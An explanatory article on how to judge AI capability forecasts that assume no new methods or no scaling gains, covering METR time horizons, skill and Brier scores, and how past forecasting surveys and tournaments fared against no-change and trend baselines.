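# How reliable are AI forecasts that assume no new methods and no further gains from scaling?

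## What these forecasts hold fixed

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do by some future date. Governments use them to write policy, and individuals use them to choose what to study or which trade to enter. An aggressive forecast assumes that progress will continue at its recent rate or faster, including through methods not yet invented. A conservative forecast assumes no new methods, no further gains from bigger systems and more computing power, or both, so it predicts little change in what AI can do.

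Conservative forecasts are only sometimes the safe choice, although they have that reputation because believing one seems to commit the reader to less. "No new methods" and "no further gains from scale" are separate claims about the world, and either can be wrong. A forecaster can make one without making the other.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most forecasts of AI ability refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a set of PhD-level science questions, and a system's score is the percentage it gets right. Because that score cannot pass 100, it levels off near the top even if ability keeps improving. Scores can also mislead about usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real work, and warns that the test questions may have appeared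 in models' training data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, works with a unit that has no upper limit. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and METR estimates the human time for the rest. The AI system then attempts the same tasks, several times each, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success:

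$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the predicted chance of success is one half, so a two-hour horizon means a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a person two hours. It does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in two hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They require little knowledge of a particular project, and a program can check the result.

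Estimates of the time horizon's growth rate are more robust than estimates of its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Also, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

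Forecasts about time horizons also apply mainly to work that can be checked. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

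### Scaling and new methods

Scaling means raising ability by using more computing power, data and model size with the same basic method. When the computing power for training increases tenfold, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount, a pattern that Bengio and colleagues say has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that these "scaling laws" are observed regularities that are not guaranteed to hold, and that they predict technical measures of performance, which may not track what a system is worth to its users. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "scaling" for the growth in resources, so "scaling will end" can mean either that companies stop buying more computing power or that more computing power stops helping.

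A new method is a change in how systems are built, trained or run that makes them more capable than the older method did at the same scale. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists by date the few methods that contributed most to today's systems. The transformer, from 2017, is a design for neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of their internal connections). Its "attention" mechanism lets the network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text, are built on the transformer. Around 2022 developers turned LLMs into chatbots by training them on human feedback, in which people judge the outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. Since 2024 developers have also trained models to reason at length, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. This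 uses more computing power per question and has brought large gains in mathematics, coding and science.

The assumption of "no new methods" is ambiguous because algorithms also improve in small steps. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Read strictly, the assumption rules out all of these improvements, since each one is a new method. Most forecasters mean only that there will be no change as large as the transformer or reasoning training. They should say so, because the two readings lead to different forecasts.

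### What "conservative" can mean

In an invented example, the best AI system solved 16% of a benchmark's 1,000 programming tasks two years ago, and the best system today solves 40%, a gain of 12 percentage points a year. Researchers can trace 5 of those yearly points to scaling and 7 to new methods. Four forecasters now predict the best score two years from now.

| What the forecaster assumes | Points from scaling | Points from new methods | Score in two years |
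|---|---|---|---|
| Ability stays as it is | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Scale still grows but buys nothing more; new methods keep arriving | 0 | 14 | 54% |
| Scale still pays; no new method appears | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Past growth continues, whatever caused it | 10 | 14 | 64% |

The 40% is a no-change forecast, which predicts that a quantity will keep its latest measured value. It is a useful baseline, but quite a strong assumption to believe, since it requires new methods and gains from scaling to stop at the same time. Of the 50% and 54% forecasts, one assumes only that new methods stop, and the other assumes only that gains from scaling stop.

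People often assume that further scaling will bring no gains without saying whether they also assume no new methods. The prediction is then 40% or 54%, depending on that unstated assumption. A ceiling forecast instead predicts that present methods will level off below a stated ability, say 55% on this benchmark, however much computing power is used. Someone could hold that view and still expect 50% in two years.

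New methods and scaling are harder to separate in practice than in the table, because a new method can create a new way to scale. With reasoning training, developers can now get better answers by letting a model work longer on each question, a kind of scaling that hardly mattered before. A forecaster in 2023 could have correctly predicted diminishing returns from larger training runs and still predicted far too low a score on the benchmark.

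The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, has drawn up four scenarios for 2030 that separate some of these assumptions. As Bengio and colleagues describe them, progress stalls if returns to larger training runs and stronger reasoning systems diminish, if computing power or investment runs short, or if no major algorithmic breakthrough comes. Progress slows if scaling and "some algorithmic innovations" still deliver, but less than before. It continues through larger training runs, stronger reasoning systems and new algorithmic innovations, so even the scenario of continued progress assumes new methods. Progress accelerates if there are significant breakthroughs and AI contributes more and more to its own development. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, labels that don't specify the cause.

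### The trend forecast

A trend forecast predicts that a quantity will keep growing at its past rate, whatever caused the growth. The 64% in the table is the trend forecast. This kind of forecast looks neutral, and METR did choose an exponential curve because it fit the data. The exponential matched the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and METR saw no slowdown that would fit a levelling curve.

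Past progress came partly from new methods, so extending the trend line assumes that new methods and the other sources of progress will keep producing gains of the same size. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a plateau is plausible and interpret METR's trend line as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue.

The assumption is clearest in the choice of starting date for the trend. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours. After another year of growth, it would be roughly 18 hours at the slowest rate, 35 at the middle rate and 87 at the fastest. Cotra (2026) describes making this choice in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The long-run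 trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median to 24 because recent growth might be faster. By early March, after a new model was measured at about 12 hours, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* attributes the faster growth to reasoning models. If that is right, a forecaster who starts the trend line in 2024 is extrapolating from years when one new method was producing gains. The forecast could still be right if reasoning training keeps responding to scale, or if something else takes over when it stops. Astral Codex Ten expects the latter, arguing that laboratories have little reason to gamble on new methods while the old one still turns scale into results, and that once it fails they will try proposals they already have. On that view, the trend continues despite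 a change of method. This is a reasonable view of how research works, but the chart alone cannot establish it.

### "If no new method appears"

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as "If no new method appears, no system will pass 60% on this benchmark within two years." The plain prediction is the same claim without the condition: "No system will pass 60% within two years." Even when the evidence for the conditional forecast is excellent, the plain prediction can be unlikely to come true, because a new method may appear.

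Suppose, on the invented benchmark, that a forecaster gives a 5% chance of passing 60% without a new method and a 60% chance with one, and thinks a new method as likely as not. The overall chance is

$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.325,$$

or about one in three. The same person is 95% sure of the conditional forecast and about 67% sure of the plain one. Getting from one to the other takes an estimate of how likely a new method is, and this is the number that tends to go missing.

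A forecast's assumption that no new methods will appear can be stated in one part of a paper and missing from another. The abstract by Ge and colleagues says that abilities "will exhibit an inflection point in the near future", but the body makes this depend on there being no further breakthrough and leaves the odds of one to others. The assumption can also get lost when an estimate about existing systems is extended to a distant date. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, examines a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In that estimate, LLMs could automate about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and about 23% of these would be worth automating, a share borrowed from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. Costs on those tasks fall by about 15%, a productivity gain of 17.6%, and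 multiplying this gain by the 4.6% share gives roughly 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for a technology he sums up as "LLMs, but better". He objects to applying it to a ten-year period, over which he expects AI to take on many tasks that present systems cannot do at all.

Even without prompting, readers mistake claims about current methods for forecasts of what will happen. A common argument is that LLMs can never become artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), so a new method is necessary and the danger is therefore far off. Astral Codex Ten grants the premise but rejects the last step, because a necessary new method could still arrive soon. Readers can make a similar mistake with scenarios. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* states that its scenarios are not predictions, but a planner who adopts the slowest one as "the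 cautious forecast" is treating it as a prediction.

People also reinterpret a plain prediction as a conditional one after it fails. If a new method arrives and models beat the benchmark, the plain prediction that they wouldn't was wrong, while the conditional forecast doesn't apply because its condition wasn't met. An author who published the plain version may then claim a condition they never stated. Even a written condition helps only if outsiders can tell whether it held. Researchers were already prompting models to reason step by step in 2022, and OpenAI released o1, the first model trained explicitly to do so, in 2024. Two honest people could disagree about whether o1 broke a "no new method" condition set in 2023, unless the forecaster had said beforehand what would count as a new method.

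### What to ask of a forecast

Three things are worth knowing about any such forecast. The first is what the forecaster has held fixed, which could be ability itself, the return on scale, the stock of methods, or the rate at which all of these have been improving. The second is how long the forecaster holds it fixed. The third is whether this is an assumption made to allow the calculation or a prediction the forecaster would defend and bet on.

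Frey and Osborne's 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers might take over, which Erdil quotes, said that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. This assumed that the method, programming by hand, would stay fixed. Frey and Osborne put no date on the claim and stated it as a fact about computers, but it was an assumption about how people would go on building them. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, overturned that assumption within the decade.

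## How to score a forecast against simple baselines

Frey and Osborne gave no date, so no day ever came on which a reader could mark their claim right or wrong. A date alone is not enough, either. Missing by ten percentage points is poor if the quantity barely moved and good if it rose by fifty, so a forecaster's error needs to stand beside the error of a forecast that took no skill to make. The procedure is short:

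1. Before anyone knows the outcome, write down the quantity, the date and whose figure will count.
2. Record the latest value of the quantity, with its date and source.
3. Compute a no-change forecast and a trend forecast for the target date.
4. When the date comes, measure every error in the same way and compare.

Most of the effort goes into the first two steps. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions of a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. One question was what the best score would be at the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects that an AI system has to fix. Only a system's first attempt at each problem counted, because working engineers usually can't see the tests that decide whether a fix is right. That rule excluded a widely reported score of 71.7% for OpenAI's reasoning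 model o3, because it was the best of five attempts.

### Measures of error

The absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, in either direction. Take again the invented benchmark on which the best system solves 40% of tasks today, and suppose that the best system two years later solves 62%. The no-change forecast missed by 22 points. The 50% forecast, which assumed that scale would pay but no new method would appear, missed by 12, and the 64% trend forecast missed by 2. With several questions, the usual summary is the mean of the absolute errors. (Forecasts of a date need another measure, such as the pace ratio, the time a forecast allowed for a result divided by the time it took.)

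A skill score compares a forecast with a baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean error of the forecast}}{\text{mean error of the baseline}}$$

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. The 50% forecast has a skill of 1 − 12/22, or 0.45, against the no-change baseline, but 1 − 12/2, or −5, against the trend forecast. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a skill score.

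For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave the event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, calls this the ignorance score. Lower is better for both scores.

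The forecaster in the earlier example gave a 5% chance of passing 60% without a new method and a 32.5% chance overall. Since the best system reached 62%, the overall forecast gets a Brier score of (0.325 − 1)², or 0.46, and a log score of 1.62. Someone who dropped the condition and published 5% as the overall forecast would get 0.90 and 4.32.

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters who know the true probability do best on average by giving it. If the true chance was 32.5%, a forecast of 32.5% would get an average Brier score of 0.219, and a forecast of 5% would get 0.295. The scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain. A Brier score on a single question can't exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit and is infinite if something given a 0% chance happens. A forecaster who is 100% sure that no new method will appear would therefore have an infinite average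 log score if one did, however good their other forecasts were.

The choice of error measure can also decide whether cautious or bold forecasts score better. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" who knew the process that generated the values forecast the true mean each day, a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05, and an "optimist" always forecast 5. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 versus the statistician's 0.97). The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast.

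The statistician lost to a constant because she gave the mean, and the best forecast under absolute error is the median. In this simulation the median was less than half the mean. Absolute error suits the AI Digest results because they use medians throughout. The group forecast is the median of each person's own median, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Percentage error relative to the outcome is a bad way to compare cautious and bold forecasts, because a positive forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. Gneiting's pessimist won on that measure too, with an error about 18 times smaller than the statistician's.

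### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task, at lower cost, by 2030. Their median is therefore a fairly aggressive forecast, and a forecast of no change is the most conservative alternative to score it against.

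Five questions were about benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld has simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which sharply changed two of the starting values.

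| Benchmark | Start, before o3 | Start, after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four percentage benchmarks, with the starting values after o3, the no-change forecast missed by 9.2, 47.0, 48.1 and 16.7 points, a mean of 30.25. The median forecast missed by 7.1, 20.0, 12.6 and 0.7, a mean of 10.1. Its skill is

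$$1 - \frac{10.1}{30.25} = 0.67.$$

RE-Bench uses a different scale, so it needs a separate calculation, which gives a skill of 1 − 0.03/0.52, or 0.94. Even this bullish group's median forecast was too low on every benchmark except SWE-bench Verified.

The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI suspects two causes, based on the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extend the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would suggest dangerous hacking ability. The second mistake concerns what companies publish rather than what models can do, but a forecast of the best published score depends on both.

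Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. The result supports the respondents' shared expectation of fast progress on benchmarks, but doesn't favour the higher forecasts over the lower ones.

Four benchmarks are also a very small sample. Wheatcroft shows that skill scores are biased in small samples, even when the forecaster and the baseline are equally good. If skill is computed from squared errors, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected skill of such a forecaster on $N$ questions is $1 - N/(N-2)$, which is −1 for four questions and −0.02 for a hundred. The AI Digest calculation uses absolute errors, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, and the bias it describes would make 0.67 too low. Still,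 0.67 could easily have come out differently, especially since scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between mean errors, which is unbiased and here favours the forecasters by 20 points.

### Which latest value to use

With the starting values from before o3, the no-change forecast misses by 39.9 points on average, and the same median forecast has a skill of 0.75. The skill is higher with this older baseline because forecasters get credit for progress that many of them had already seen. The AI Futures Project counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after it. The later starting values are fairer for most of them, though it would be best to score each group against what it could have known when it answered.

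Even the latest value, which the no-change baseline starts from, was open to dispute. Under the survey's rule, o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified didn't count, and the best valid score at the end of December was 62%. On Cybench, Binksmith and colleagues learned later that a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, ten points above the figure they had given respondents. Correcting both values leaves the overall skill at 0.67, because one correction raises the no-change error and the other lowers it by almost the same amount. But on SWE-bench Verified alone, the forecasters' skill is 0.23 if the baseline starts at 71.7%, 0.62 if it starts at 62% and 0.73 if it starts at 55%.

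A trend forecast also needs an earlier value and a definition of "the same rate". The best OSWorld score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% by the end of the year. Adding the same number of points each month gives 43% for December 2025, while multiplying by the same factor gives 69%. The actual score was 72.6%, so the median forecast of 60% was more accurate than the first trend but less accurate than the second. The second trend's accuracy is partly luck, though, because growth by a constant factor would have taken the score past 100% in the spring of 2026.

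A longer series makes a better trend baseline. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which leading models have improved roughly in a straight line. A line fitted to the models available at the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning models and say they deliberately chose that date as the worst moment for trend forecasting. The small error despite the arrival of a new method is encouraging for trend forecasts, though it is a single case.

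A trend baseline is much harder to beat than a no-change baseline. Ajeya Cotra's registered forecasts for 2026 include a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's running version of this scale. The top score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so the trend forecast is 169.5. If her forecast proves right, it will show skill relative to the no-change baseline but essentially none relative to the trend.

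### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

Forecasters in the survey also predicted the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The starting figure was 4.7 billion dollars, the median forecast was 16 billion, and the outcome was 30.4 billion. A forecast of no change would have missed by 25.7 billion, while the median forecast missed by 14.4 billion, which gives a skill of 0.44.

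The forecast no longer shows any skill when the baseline is a growth trend. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from 1.3 billion dollars in October 2023 to 3.6 billion in August 2024, a rate of about 3.4 times a year. Applying that rate to the starting figure for one year gives 16 billion, the same as the median forecast. The starting figure was also out of date, because its OpenAI component came from August. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about 6.4 billion, and the same growth rate would have raised that to about 22 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, so a current starting figure would have removed only part of the error.

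Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast revenue of 17 billion. She had overestimated most of the benchmark scores, which reverses the common view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness. The respondents as a group were also overconfident about revenue. The 80% confidence intervals they gave contained the answer only 57.7% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% on the five benchmarks.

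A no-change baseline beat the median forecast on public concern. The polling company Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% were naming computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. The baseline missed by about 0.2 percentage points and the median forecast by almost 1.4, which gives a skill of about −5. With a baseline of 0.45%, the average for March to December 2024, the skill is nearly −7. The scores are this negative mostly because the baseline missed by so little, but the forecast was clearly worse. Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to push concern up sharply. Epoch AI also suspects that many simply picked a round number.

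Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median respondent's Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.26. A forecaster certain of no change would have had a Brier score of 1 on each question and an infinite log score. Answering 50% to every question would have scored slightly better than the median respondent on both the Brier score (0.25 against 0.26) and the log score (1.00 against 1.03).

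That verdict depends on the chemical and biological question, which the final results count as a "yes". In May 2025, after OpenAI rewrote its rating scheme in April, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved. Without it, the mean Brier score would be 0.14 and the respondents would have clearly beaten the coin flip. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI had stopped rating that risk.

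### Errors near 0% and 100%

Percentage points are a poor unit at the ends of a scale. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of problems a system solves, and going from 98% to 99% halves the number it fails, yet both changes count for less than going from 50% to 53%. The usual remedy is the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reason is that, in Ho and colleagues' model of benchmark scores, the logit of a score rises in a straight line with capability. The model gives a system with capability $C$ a score of $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$ on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function and $\alpha$ depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. The logit of the score is then $\alpha(C - D)$. A gain of one logit takes a system from 2% to 5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. For a quantity with no upper limit,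 such as revenue, a plain logarithm serves the same purpose. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and the no-change baseline was too low by a factor of 6.5.

On the logit scale, the median forecast's skill on the four percentage benchmarks is 0.61 if the no-change baseline uses the values after o3, and 0.76 if it uses the values before. The overall result is the same as in percentage points, but on SWE-bench Verified no change now narrowly beats the forecast. The no-change value of 71.7% is 0.51 logits from the outcome, and the forecasters' 88% is 0.55 logits away. Most of the year's rise on FrontierMath came early, when o3 raised the score from 2% to 24% in December 2024. That jump accounts for almost four fifths of the total rise to 40.7% on the logit scale, and a little over half in percentage points.

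The choice of scale also affects trend forecasts. Extending the OSWorld scores in a straight line on the logit scale gives 54% for December 2025, between the 43% and 69% from the other two methods. Unlike those methods, it can never forecast a score above 100%. A forecaster should choose the scale in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results makes it possible to favor one method.

### Saturated and revised tests

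The logit treats 100% as the highest possible score, but flawed questions can lower the real maximum. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. These 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a system that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, below the median respondent's forecast of 88%.

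Some models did solve flawed problems, apparently with the help of leaked answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem statements from memory. Epoch AI cites a lower error rate for the questions, 5% to 10%, and notes that 87% of them have been solved by at least one model. On either estimate, 88% was close to or above the real maximum, so the forecasters' seven-point miss is weak evidence that they overestimated progress in programming.

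Switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, didn't solve the problem. OpenAI recommended it as the replacement, and the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work, which lowers scores, and others accepted incomplete work, which raises them.

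Other outcomes in the survey depended on the version of the test or on who ran it. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI revised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and this revision lowers the forecasters' overall skill score from 0.70 to 0.67. The 82% on Cybench was 32 of 39 tasks, because Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the original 40. FrontierMath's starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was about 18.7%. None of these differences reverses the result of the comparison with a no-change forecast, but together they make the second decimal place of a skill score too uncertain to use.

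### The 2026 audit of progress evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asked whether the public record can support forecasts with specific dates. He had set out to make one, but found that the data he needed rarely existed for the same systems. His audit covers 62 AI systems and evidence published up to 12 August 2026. Training compute was public for 43 systems and METR's 50% time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute figure but no time horizon. Most of the closed systems had no compute figure, including all those released in 2026.

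A forecaster who holds scaling fixed needs to estimate how much of past progress came from computing power. That requires knowing both what each system can do and how much computing power went into it. Seven systems are too few to separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms or data, and they are clustered in time.

The evidence also comes mostly from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Weighted by their share of the results, the 16 sources are equivalent to 1.85 sources of equal size. The 52 measurements share tasks and statistical methods, so a flaw in either would affect them all. A forecaster who was right about many of them has therefore passed fewer independent tests than the count suggests.

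Costa then checked whether scores stay comparable when a benchmark changes. For seven systems measured on both versions of METR's time horizon, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a tenfold gain on the old version would be about sixteenfold on the new one. A forecast made on the old version and scored on the new one could therefore look too conservative just because the version had changed.

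He ran the same check on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. For six systems measured on both, the slope linking the two tests was 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test shifted every score by the same amount, so whether it stretched the gaps between scores depends on the scale used.

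The 62 systems are a chosen sample, and so few were tested on both versions that Costa could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both. He recommends that anyone revising a benchmark test a planned set of older systems, spanning the old range of scores, on the new version. He also asks forecasters to state, before the results come in, the benchmark version, the tools and computing budget each system may use, and the scoring rule.

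## How cautious forecasts of AI progress have done

Few forecasts old enough to score meet the standard Costa recommends, but several large groups of people wrote down numbers and dates before anyone knew the outcomes. They took part in a prize contest in 2021, a tournament in 2022, an expert panel that began in 2025 and a series of surveys of AI researchers. The organisers asked most of them to predict what would happen, including the effects of any new methods. A low number is cautious, but it is a conservative forecast only if the forecaster reached it by assuming that new methods or gains from scaling would stop. The reasons some forecasters gave show that this assumption was common but far from universal.

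### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. The entrants came from Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that the group had compiled, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

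The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the entrants' combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports an outcome of 50.3%, which Google released on the day the forecast fell due. A forecast of no change would have missed by 43.4 points and the entrants' forecast missed by 37.6, a skill of 0.13 (or 0.26 on the logit scale). On MMLU the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video scores also rose somewhat faster than forecast, but scores on the altered images came in somewhat below the forecast, so the entrants weren't too cautious about everything.

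Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting. Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty they could express. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought this limit might account for his miss on MMLU, but that the MATH result would very probably have beaten his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026 with no such limit. The 50.3% reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecast for 2025 was as high as 52%, and he suspects that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the contest's entrants. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do.

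A new method probably explains part of the miss. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only MATH results available to the forecasters came from models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Google's model wrote out its steps. Extending the earlier results had the same effect as assuming that methods would stay fixed, whether or not the forecasters believed they would.

Steinhardt changed his own forecasts after a single surprise. In July 2022 he predicted the June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, according to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

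### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

After the MATH surprise, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

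By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of them concerned AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts), and a fourth concerned a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

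| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong, but they also gave each of these outcomes a probability below 50%. A 2.3% forecast for something that happens has a log score of 5.4, where lower is better and a 50% forecast scores 1. The superforecasters' caution about AI doesn't seem to reflect poor forecasting in general, since over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

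Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is only weak evidence in favor of conservative AI forecasts, because the result covers all 38 questions together and most of them weren't about AI. Many were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, and a prediction of no change is hard to beat on such questions. For instance, forecasters did worse than that prediction on green technology because they expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in a year, respectively, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

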